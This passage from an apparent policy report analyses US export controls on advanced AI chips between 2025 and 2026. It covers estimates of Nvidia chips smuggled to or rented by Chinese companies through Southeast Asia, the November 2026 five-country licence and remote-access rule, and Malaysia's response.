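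Exporters had to certify that the sales would not delay American orders and that shipments of a product to China and Macau would not exceed half of those to US customers. An independent American laboratory had to test the chips. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) links the change to a 25 per cent tariff on the same class of chips. Trump tied the tariff to an earlier plan to allow H200 sales to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Alper and Nellis reported in March that security requirements were still holding up the shipments.

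Even if the sales went ahead, hosts abroad would keep much of their appeal. Patel and colleagues estimate that a GB300 has a TPP of about 60,800, nearly three times the limit for China, so a Chinese developer that wanted the best chips would still have to use them elsewhere. Buying them there would also be difficult. Morgan Lewis notes that a Chinese-owned company in Singapore, for example, would still face a presumption of denial for a chip that its parent might be able to import into China. BIS's May 2026 reminder to exporters covered such companies even in Malaysia and the UAE, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq. Renting from a locally owned operator therefore remained the obvious alternative.

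BIS published stricter chip rental terms for China than for the UAE. An exporter to China had to list remote users based in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, or owned by companies from those places. The recipient had to control who rented the chips to train or run models. The July rule on the UAE has no such provisions.

### Arguments for and against bargaining

Supporters see the agreements as a way to fit the terms to each country. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the November 2025 approvals as part of a policy of "Compute Diplomacy" and values them as a regulatory precedent. Unlike the diffusion rule's uniform allocation, a negotiated limit can reflect the projects a country plans and the security it can provide. Such a limit also needs a willing partner. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department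 Authorization* (2025), the UAE's ambassador in Washington credits the approval to sustained talks between the governments and lists Emirati investments in American data centres, energy and chipmaking.

The UAE's promotion to Country Group A:5 is the best evidence for this view. The diffusion rule had no procedure for moving a middle-tier country up, but the UAE moved up 14 months after signing its agreement. BIS said the country's export controls helped earn the promotion. The war with Iran makes it hard to tell how much those controls mattered, and another government might conclude that military help counts for more.

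Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official now at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the March draft could help prevent chips from being diverted to China. But Khan found its worldwide licence requirement too broad and saw a risk that officials would use it as "negotiation leverage with allies rather than for security". *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reports that critics fear the UAE's computing power could be rented to China. The requirements on remote access may prevent this, but outsiders cannot check them because they are unpublished.

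Negotiation was also slow, as Carnegie had warned in 2025. AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, observed that the early US-Emirati meetings produced few actionable details. G42 waited six months for its first approval, even though both presidents supported the project. A country with less to invest could wait longer or get nothing, no matter how well it supervised its data centres.

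Staged approvals give the United States continuing influence, because it can withhold the next delivery from a country that breaks its promises, and G42's licence-free access expires within a year. But the Commerce Department monitors compliance and also promotes the sales. When it announced the Qatar agreement, it also celebrated a $2.4 billion trade surplus and an economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion. If its inspectors found a serious violation in Doha, the department would have to weigh halting deliveries against those interests, and the published terms do not require it to halt them.

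## 2025 and 2026: evidence on diverted and rented chips

While the United States negotiated with the Gulf states, companies in Malaysia, Thailand and most other middle-tier countries could again import advanced AI chips without a licence. BIS allowed this until November 2026, when it began requiring licences for five countries. Some of the chips imported before then stayed in those countries and served lawful customers. Smugglers took others to China, in breach of US export law. Others stayed in place, but Chinese companies rented them over the internet, which was generally legal.

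Smuggled chips can be hard to tell from rented ones. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found traces of Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the GB300, in models from Chinese developers. Either a smuggled chip in Beijing or a rented one in Malaysia could leave such traces.

### Chips installed in host countries

Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of graphics processors in the first four months of 2025, according to Taiwanese government figures that TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) cites at second hand. April accounted for $2.74 billion of this, and some buyers may have been rushing to beat the diffusion rule's May deadline. These figures do not show how many of the chips stayed in Malaysia.

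Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimates the size of large data centres from satellite images, permits and knowledge of how companies build them. Its *DayOne Nusajaya* covers one campus in the Malaysian state of Johor. The owner of the campus's chips is unknown. Epoch AI estimates the campus's computing power at about 34,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, 282,000 in January 2026 and 584,000 in October 2026. The last figure is partly a projection, because four of the buildings were still unfinished in April and Epoch AI allowed six months for them to be completed and reach full capacity.

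Even on the January figure, the cap would have mattered. In just over a year, the campus added about 248,000 H100-equivalents, five times Malaysia's basic allocation of 49,900, which was the most the whole country could have received under ordinary licences in three years. By October the campus held nearly 12 times that allocation. Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit performance, whereas BIS would have used each chip's highest score at any bit length, so the chips would have used up at least as much of the allocation as these figures suggest.

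Any owner would have needed validated status. One national operator could not have filled the campus, because its ceiling in late 2026 would have been about 270,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of what the campus had added since 2024. Under the 7 per cent limit, a single universal operator could have owned everything there only if it had about 8.3 million H100-equivalents worldwide. The rule would have permitted several vetted owners, so the campus might still have grown as large.

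The rating agency Moody's, quoted by TechNode Global, puts installed data centre capacity at around 897 megawatts, apparently for all of Johor. Epoch AI's estimate of 473 megawatts for this campus is plausible compared with that total, though Moody's figure would include data centres that do no AI work.

If one developer used the entire campus and each chip sustained 40 per cent of its peak speed, a training run would pass 10²⁶ operations in about five days. Several customers probably share the site, so this calculation is not evidence that such a run took place. But the US rules that BIS was enforcing set no limit on the size of training runs there.

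Thailand is a less certain case. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, writes that a Bangkok company called OBON reportedly received at least about $2.5 billion worth of servers. They would have needed over 100 megawatts, in a country with only a few hundred megawatts of data centre capacity. Purchases that large would have exceeded Thailand's allocation, but American prosecutors allege that most of the servers went on to China, so the chips installed in Thailand may not have exceeded it.

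The figures for the two countries, and for the United Arab Emirates, measure different things:

| Host | What the figure measures | H100-equivalents | Multiple of the basic allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Chips installed at one campus, October 2026 | 584,000 | 11.7 |
| Thailand | Chips reportedly delivered to one buyer, many of which may have left | About 141,000 | 2.8 |
| United Arab Emirates | G42's first approval, November 2025, not chips installed | About 134,000 | 2.7 |

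### Chips diverted to China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of smuggling. Its central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled to China through 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI combined two calculations of the same quantity to produce this estimate.

One of Epoch AI's estimates starts with indictments and press investigations, which together allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or missing. Epoch AI reduced this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scaled the result up to allow for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, was that a quarter of diversion had been detected, which means multiplying the detected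 amount by four. Its range for the detection rate was 10 to 80 per cent, which corresponds to multipliers from 10 down to 1.25. The median estimate is about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The other estimate starts with the sellers in China, where trading in these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the estimated number of vendors by the number of chips each might handle in a year, generally between 204 and 12,000, then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports. The median is about 700,000 chips, with an even wider range.

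Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total in the first calculation. US prosecutors have accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million worth to China, though they also allege that most of the servers went there. The other case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. Nvidia looked for them at the US government's request and initially found about 86,000.

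Epoch AI counts the other 50,000 as about 111,000 H100-equivalents of possible smuggling. But Grunewald reports that Nvidia later said it had found "substantially" all of the missing chips at other warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Without Megaspeed, the alleged total would fall to about 171,000. Two people also told The Information that a Megaspeed executive had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. Epoch AI's table doesn't include this allegation, which would raise the total, though some of these chips may already be counted.

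The courts have confirmed much less. A plea agreement in the case of the company Hao Global indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China. A Supermicro co-founder faces charges. The chief executive of Aperia, a Singapore cloud company that Epoch AI links to about 10,000 chips, has pleaded not guilty.

Other analysts have reached broadly similar figures:

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90 per cent range |
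|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 chips |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement among the three estimates would be stronger support if they were independent. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, projected its 2025 figure from the CNAS estimate for 2024, and Epoch AI took parts of its resale calculation from the same CNAS work. If CNAS misjudged the number of vendors or their sales, the error would affect all three.

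In November 2026, SemiAnalysis wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had "ultimately ended up in China". The estimate comes from the firm's commercial supply-chain model of where every AI chip is made and sent. The 1.5-gigawatt figure excludes the weaker chips that Nvidia designed to comply with US rules. The article doesn't give a range or a start date for the figure.

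The number of chips a gigawatt can power depends on their type. At Nusajaya, the buildings finished by 2024 hold about 680 H100-equivalents per megawatt and the later ones about 1,300. At those ratios, 1.5 gigawatts is between 1 and 2 million H100-equivalents. That is more than Epoch AI's median, but the 1.5-gigawatt figure may include most of 2026.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published on 4 December, compares Chinese and Taiwanese customs records. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it was shipped, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia can appear in China's figures but not in Taiwan's figures for China.

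Such a gap does not prove smuggling, because the same customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. Nanos and colleagues used prices to tell AI servers from ordinary ones. Servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which they consider possible only if many contained AI chips. They estimate the suspicious trade in 2026 at about $11 billion or more. At the ratio of computing power to price in the Supermicro case, that sum would buy about 620,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as many as Epoch AI's median estimate for all the years through 2025. Price is reasonable evidence of AI chips, but it does not identify the chips in any particular server.

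Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found a similar mismatch on a single route. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports.

In *Covert Compute*, a study for the Washington research organisation C4ADS, Kondi (2026) identified 50 individual shipments diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, less than half of one per cent of the gap that Juniewicz found. Kondi counted only chips that the records named explicitly and expects the true total to be much larger.

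Customs seizures are also small. OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026) describes the seizure of 72 servers in June. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports a seizure in October and notes that in 2025, under American pressure, Malaysia introduced permits for shipping US-origin AI chips. These seizures show that the Malaysian government was doing some chip security work, but they don't show what share of the smuggling it stopped.

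Nvidia had long denied that smugglers were taking its most advanced chips to China. On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling. Huang also testified that Megaspeed had not wanted Nvidia to examine some of the chips at its data centres, and that Nvidia had stopped selling to it in June 2025.

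Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang maintained Nvidia itself had complied with export controls. His admission about smuggling carries weight because it went against the company's interest. It makes it very hard to argue that no smuggling took place, but it does not help choose between estimates of 300,000 and 1.6 million chips.

### Chips rented to Chinese companies

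None of these smuggling estimates includes chips that Chinese companies rented abroad. Such rentals were already well established when BIS issued the diffusion rule. SemiAnalysis (2025) wrote at the time that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had "unfettered access" to chips outside China through various cloud companies.

By October 2026, Chinese companies had remote access to about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad, according to a South China Morning Post report summarised in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). The report, which predates BIS's control on remote computing, forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If the 2026 estimate is about right, renting gave Chinese developers more foreign computing power than smuggling had by the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips. Grunewald, who worked on the CNAS estimate, thinks smuggled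 and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

Megaspeed did most of its known business this way. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026), Megaspeed filled data centres across Southeast Asia with Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies. This was generally lawful if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China.

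However, a customer can have some control over chips it doesn't own. Alibaba, one of Megaspeed's customers, reportedly lent the company money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. A customer that is also a secured lender has more influence over the chips than an ordinary tenant.

Chinese financing documents indicate that Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor. Moonshot disputes the documents. If the documents are accurate, the chips should be counted as smuggled, because someone must have brought the servers into China.

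Patel and colleagues see three advantages for the United States in letting Chinese developers rent chips abroad: American companies earn the profits, US officials can monitor what the developers do, and the United States can cut off their access almost instantly. The third advantage is the strongest, since the United States can reach a chip in Malaysia more easily than one in Shenzhen. Monitoring is more doubtful because it depends on the operator's cooperation, and the US rules then in force did not generally require a Malaysian company to report what its customers trained.

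The Malaysian government did not appear to be keeping track either. When the press reported in June 2025 that Chinese engineers had brought training data to Malaysia on hard drives, the trade ministry said it was "verifying the matter", according to Fortune (2025). The permits Malaysia introduced later that year cover chip shipments, not what customers train on the chips.

The diffusion rule would have reduced this trade mainly by limiting the supply of chips, because its restrictions on renting applied mostly to the largest training runs. Megaspeed would probably have failed BIS's ownership checks for validated operators, if the reports about its links to China are correct.

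### The dispute over Chinese-owned subsidiaries

A Chinese company would not need to smuggle or rent chips if its own subsidiary in Malaysia or Singapore could buy them. BIS had required a licence for such purchases since 2023. The diffusion rule moved the licence requirement for some chips to a different part of the regulations. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, some exporters asked whether it had also stopped enforcing the older requirement.

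Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington on 29 May 2026. It alleged that the administration's decisions had left Chinese companies' access to the most advanced chips unrestricted. Two days later, BIS published guidance stating that exporters "must continue to obtain an export license" if the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the buyer was located.

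The word "continue" reflected BIS's position that the requirement had applied without a break since 2023, which would make any unlicensed sales in the meantime violations. But Bloomberg reported that some administration officials privately believed the decision not to enforce the rule had opened a gap. The officials also disagreed about whether companies had used the gap to send Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore. Tech Times puts the gap at nearly 18 months, but the guidance came only about twelve and a half months after the May 2025 announcement.

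BIS's reading is the more natural one, since a sale to a Chinese subsidiary needed a licence under both the 2023 controls and the diffusion rule. But the agency waited a year to state its position so plainly. An exporter accused of an illegal sale in early 2026 could cite that delay, and officials' own doubts, in its defence.

Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips that Chinese subsidiaries bought in this period. Any that stayed in Southeast Asia would be missing from estimates of smuggling into China, and their users would not have had to rent them. They would also be harder to control than rented chips, because a subsidiary that runs its own data centre has no local provider that could disconnect it.

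### What an enforced cap might have changed

BIS never enforced the cap anywhere, so researchers have no comparison group for testing it. Smuggling rose after May 2025, but it had already been rising. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is about 159,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 480,000 for 2025. Other policies also changed during that time. In April 2025 the United States began requiring licences for Nvidia's H20, which gave Chinese buyers more reason to turn to smugglers.

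A cap could have reduced smuggling by making it difficult for one company, such as OBON, to order tens of thousands of chips unnoticed. But smugglers could still have placed small orders or used several countries' allocations. Nanos and colleagues believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest source of smuggled chips, and the country allocations would not have limited American buyers.

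Nearly all of this evidence concerns computing power that reached China or Chinese companies. Analysts count this access because US law seeks to prevent it and because it leaves traces in customs records and court files. No comparable estimate exists of how much dangerous or untested training developers of any nationality did in Malaysia, Thailand or any other host country. Smuggling chips to China leaves fewer in the host country, which works against the growth of a compute haven. If Malaysia stopped all smuggling, it would keep more chips, and its government would still not know what anyone was training on them.

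## November 2026: formal rescission and the five-country licence rule

On 16 November 2026, 18 months after promising to replace the diffusion rule, BIS released a new chip export rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. It formally ended the diffusion rule. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American. They also need one for chips going to any data centre abroad that supplies a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, such as China.

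The Treasury Department and the National Security Council, not BIS, drafted the rule, according to BIS's announcement (BIS, 2026). Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS's parent agency, the Commerce Department, was facing criticism at the time, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help it respond. BIS still has to interpret the text and decide on licence applications.

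Like the diffusion rule, this is an interim final rule, which binds companies before BIS has considered public comments. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the department relied on a 2018 export control law to skip the usual notice. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so it may still revise parts of the 132-page text.

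The text uses "super intelligence" (SI) where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence". A footnote attributes this to an executive order called "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". The new name does not change which chips BIS controls.

### What BIS removed and what it kept

BIS removed the worldwide licence requirement. This also ended the tiers and country allocations, because they only determined who could avoid that requirement and how many licences BIS would grant. BIS also withdrew the 2025 changes to the validated end user programme. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that BIS removed several licence exceptions and the control on model weights. Under that control, a Malaysian company that trained a large closed model at home might have needed a US licence to send the weights to Indonesia.

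BIS had never enforced these provisions, so removing them changed little in daily trade. But it settled whether exporters still had to follow the published text.

The regulations again separately set out the older licence requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include Saudi Arabia and Vietnam.

Two parts of the diffusion rule survive: the manufacturing exception and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule. If BIS had restored the narrower pre-2025 version of the foreign direct product rule, a server maker in Taiwan might have been able to ship straight to Malaysia or Brazil without a US licence, because neither country is in the Country Groups that version covered. The new controls would then have missed much of the trade they were meant to cover.

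The validated end user programme for data centres predates the diffusion rule. If its original 2024 terms apply again, a Malaysian operator finally has a reason to seek approval under them.

### Licences for five countries

The new requirement covers exports to the five countries and transfers within them. A distributor in Kuala Lumpur needs a US licence to sell a server full of H100s to another Malaysian company, even if the server has been in the country for months.

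In the rule's summary, BIS says it chose the five countries because they present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", but in the background section it calls the risk "unacceptable". These are different tests, since a risk can be above average and still be small. Public evidence of diversion from customs records, prosecutions and press investigations points to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, but there is much less about Brazil. Kondi traced smuggled shipments through India, which BIS left off the list.

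The exemption for American buyers covers companies headquartered in the United States and foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is there. In return, the seller must file reports, which Stan describes as monthly. BIS has not capped the exemption at a share of the company's worldwide capacity. Under the diffusion rule, an American company with one million H100-equivalents could have placed up to 70,000 of them in Malaysia as a universal validated operator, but it can now place all of them there.

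Companies from allied countries do not get this treatment. A Japanese or German company building in Johor needs a licence, just as a Malaysian one does, but in 2025 it could have applied for universal validated status on nearly the same terms as an American competitor.

The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. This lets the department respond quickly if smugglers move to unlisted countries, which was Carnegie's worry about short lists in 2025, though chips would already have started to arrive there.

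Most former middle-tier countries are in the same licensing position as in 2024. India, Poland, Switzerland and Mexico were in the middle tier, and none was in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 when BIS issued the diffusion rule. Unless BIS has since moved them into one of those groups, their local companies can import any number of H100s without a destination licence, though a company's owners or customers can still make a licence necessary.

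BIS also made it harder to get round the controls by designing a chip instead of buying one. Contract manufacturers must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data centre chip unless they have grounds not to. According to Morrison Foerster, the new rule narrows those grounds, depending on where the chip's designer or the designer's ultimate parent is based. BIS aimed the change at designers in places that face a licence requirement for AI chips, which now include the five countries.

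### Computing power for Chinese companies

Until November 2026, US export law mostly did not restrict rented computing power. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations, and confirmed this in 2014 (law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). Megaspeed and similar companies built their business on that position.

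BIS still doesn't treat the rental itself as an export, but it now controls the chips according to what the data centre will do with them. A seller needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre that will supply more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in D:5 or Macau, or to their subsidiaries. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking.

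The threshold is low compared with the size of modern data centres:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100-equivalents

Fewer than 200 of the newer GB300 chips would reach the licence threshold, based on Patel and colleagues' estimate of the chip's TPP. The Nusajaya campus in Johor had an estimated 584,000 H100-equivalents in October 2026, so its owners could supply Chinese companies with just over 0.1% of that capacity before needing a licence.

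Suppose that a Chinese developer rents exactly 758 H100s and that each sustains 40 per cent of its peak speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

758 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

In 90 days the developer could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a ninth of the estimated total for training GPT-4. Reaching the diffusion rule's threshold of 10²⁶ would take more than ten years. The new limit is far stricter for Chinese tenants than the 2025 ban on training the largest closed models, and it applies to both training and running models. It is close to the threshold of 1,000 data centre chips that Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023, but their proposal would have covered every developer.

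BIS adds together the computing power of "linked data centres", meaning facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't escape the threshold by spreading a customer across linked sites. If a Chinese company rents 400 H100s in Johor and another 400 on the Indonesian island of Batam, each site supplies about 6.3 million TPP. If the sites are linked, the total is 12.7 million and the operator needs a licence. Each site stays under the threshold if unrelated companies own the two and have not linked them. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

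The control also applies to chips after delivery. An operator that imported H100s for a Malaysian bank and later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer needs a licence for the change of use, even if it took no part in the original export. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not remove the licence requirement. US export rules often exempt foreign products when American parts make up only a small share of their value, but BIS does not allow that exemption here.

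The controls on destination and on customers can apply separately or together. In these examples, a customer that rents chips rents 1,000 H100s, or 15.8 million TPP:

| Owner and place of the data centre | Customer | Does the seller of the chips need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| American company in Malaysia | Malaysian developer | No, if it files the reports |
| American company in Malaysia | Chinese developer | Yes, because of the customer |
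| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Malaysian developer | Yes, because of the destination |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Chinese developer | Yes, for both reasons |
| Indian company in India | Indian developer | No |
| Indian company in India | Chinese developer | Yes, because of the customer |

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each user sees, because it did not consider them a comparable threat. ByteDance could therefore rent 5,000 H100s abroad to select TikTok videos without triggering the control on data centres, but it could not use them to train a chatbot. The same chips can do either job, so the exemption will depend heavily on what customers tell data centre operators.

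BIS reviews applications under the data centre control case by case, but it still presumes denial for direct sales of the most powerful chips to China. A Chinese developer that wants GB300s therefore has a better legal chance of renting them in Malaysia than of importing them, although BIS presents the rule as a way to align remote access with its controls on physical shipments.

The new control also doesn't cover chips that never leave the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre there and use it from abroad.

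### Data centres that already serve Chinese tenants

Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to an operator that needs new chips every year, but a weaker one to a company that has all the chips it wants and plans to rent them out until they wear out.

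The rule may also affect past business. Morrison Foerster finds that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. An operator accused of breaking the law could point to the 2009 opinion.

BIS had earlier been more lenient about installed chips. In its May 2026 guidance on companies with Chinese parents, it told data centres that might have received chips without a required licence that they did not have to stop using them "until further notice" (Hogan Lovells, *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*, 2026).

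### Countries that "tolerate evasion"

According to the rule's summary, the Commerce Department "will be actively monitoring for countries that tolerate evasion" of the rule. For those countries, it will consider import restrictions, new licence requirements for advanced chips, and "downgrading the country's status in the U.S. export control regime". The summary also mentions the Entity List and temporary export bans for foreign people and companies involved in the evasion.

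Like the diffusion rule, this makes chip supply depend on how a government behaves, but it uses a penalty instead of a reward. In 2025 a middle-tier government started with a limit and could raise it by making commitments. India, for example, now starts with no limit but could lose its access if Washington judged that it had tolerated evasion. The threat also affects governments that would never have bothered to negotiate for a larger allocation. Import restrictions could hurt even exporters that have nothing to do with AI. Trager and colleagues also wanted to combine trade sanctions with control of chip supply, but to enforce AI safety standards.

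The summary does not define "toleration", and it is not obvious what counts. A minister who knowingly protects a smuggling ring clearly tolerates evasion, but a customs service that lacks the staff to open servers may only be weak. Rented computing power is harder to classify, because an operator in Johor that rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer without a licence may be breaking American law while obeying every Malaysian one. If Malaysia does nothing, Washington could call that toleration, even though Malaysia's parliament never adopted the regulation it is declining to enforce.

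An older precedent has a clearer test. According to *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*, when BIS issued its first broad chip controls on China, it also announced that it might tighten restrictions on companies whose governments prevented American officials from checking how they used exported goods. It is much easier to agree on whether a government has let inspectors in than on whether it has tried hard enough to find smugglers.

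The Commerce Department, which also negotiated the Gulf agreements, does the monitoring and decides which consequences to consider. A single government therefore judges others by its own rule, whereas the schemes researchers proposed in 2023 and 2024 would have had an international body set standards and audit states against them. A country that buys a lot from the United States or invests there might reasonably expect more patience than one that does neither.

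The summary covers who can add a country to the list of five but not how one can be removed. BIS can amend its regulations, and other governments will probably look to its promotion of the UAE in July 2026 for guidance. That case suggests that better enforcement helps, but Malaysia cannot learn from it how much enforcement would be enough without the UAE's investments or its help in the war with Iran. Singapore was already prosecuting a case over $390 million of servers when BIS put it on the list, so prosecution alone does not keep a country off.

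All of this concerns chip security. A government that lets a local company train a model that could help terrorists does not count as tolerating evasion of this rule, as long as the company has no Chinese owner and its chips arrived lawfully. Governments also get no credit under the rule for having strict AI safety laws.

### The 2025 and 2026 designs compared

| | January 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
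| Countries covered | Every country, with an exemption for companies from the United States and 18 allies operating in those places | Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and five named countries; data centres anywhere abroad if they supply enough computing power to companies from D:5 or Macau |
| Quantity limits | 49,900 H100-equivalents per middle-tier country, or up to twice that with government assurances; separate ceilings for validated operators | No country allocation; a licence threshold of about 760 H100-equivalents for computing power supplied to companies from D:5 or Macau |
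| Conditions on operators | For validated operators: certified site security, half-yearly chip counts and a ban on training the largest closed models | Checks on customers and their owners; licences for supplying companies from D:5 or Macau above the threshold |
| Conditions on host governments | Assurances could double the allocation and open the national validated route | Possible penalties for tolerating evasion |
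| A local company training an unsupervised model | A validated operator needed permission above 10²⁶ operations. A company with ordinary licences did not by default, but needed a licence to send such a model's closed weights abroad | No new limit on the size of the training run and no control on the weights. In the five countries, the company needs a licence for its chips |

The 2026 rule responds much better to the evidence from Southeast Asia. The diffusion rule restricted rentals to Chinese companies mainly for the largest training runs, whereas the new threshold applies to almost any Chinese tenant that needs a large cluster. The new rule also covers data centres in Germany and Japan, where the diffusion rule would have imposed no cap on chips for companies from allied countries.

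The five-country rule does less to limit the accumulation of computing power itself. Under the diffusion rule, an Indian company that wanted 200,000 H100s would have had to become a validated operator. It can now buy them without a destination licence or any of the conditions attached to that status. If India supervised AI development weakly, developers from India, Europe or the United States could use the chips to train a dangerous model there, and American export law would affect them only if they had a restricted parent company or intended a prohibited use.

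For the five countries, the comparison depends on how BIS uses its discretion. With each licence, officials can ask who will use the chips and attach conditions, including conditions on training. BIS could demand more of a Malaysian data centre than it demanded of ordinary licence holders in 2025, or it could approve large orders quickly in return for investment. The diffusion rule's published caps gave governments and companies more certainty about how many chips they could get.

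American companies are the main exception to the licence rule in the five countries. They can build there without meeting the site security conditions that validated operators would have faced, although they need a licence to supply a large Chinese customer. US officials can act against them at home, which probably makes diversion less likely. But the monthly reports cover chip shipments, and the exemption does not require the companies to monitor what their other customers train.

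### Malaysia's response

Malaysia's first reaction was to tell its industry to comply, in remarks by the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, on 18 November (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Data centres had brought the country almost $100 billion of investment since 2021, so it had much to lose from a longer dispute with the main supplier of chips.

The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that Johari asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and how they applied to data centre services for third parties, which is the rental business. The ministry planned to notify 117 approved data centre projects once it officially received the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*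 (2026). The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports calls within Malaysia for more guidance and support for companies.

The Malaysian government also began to look for smuggled chips. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reports that customs and enforcement agencies would help with the review. A government would take this kind of step to show that it does not tolerate evasion.

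In return, Malaysia was asking Washington by 1 December for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. Johari told parliament that the authorities could not enforce the American rules without knowing who the buyers were (reported in The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026)). The complaint is partly fair, because customs records put AI servers in the same category as ordinary ones, and American officials can get sales records from Nvidia more easily than Malaysian officials can. But Malaysia, one of the world's largest hosts of AI chips, also admitted by asking that it did not have a reliable list of who owned them. If Washington withholds the names and then punishes Malaysia for failing to find the smugglers, other governments will have less reason to cooperate.

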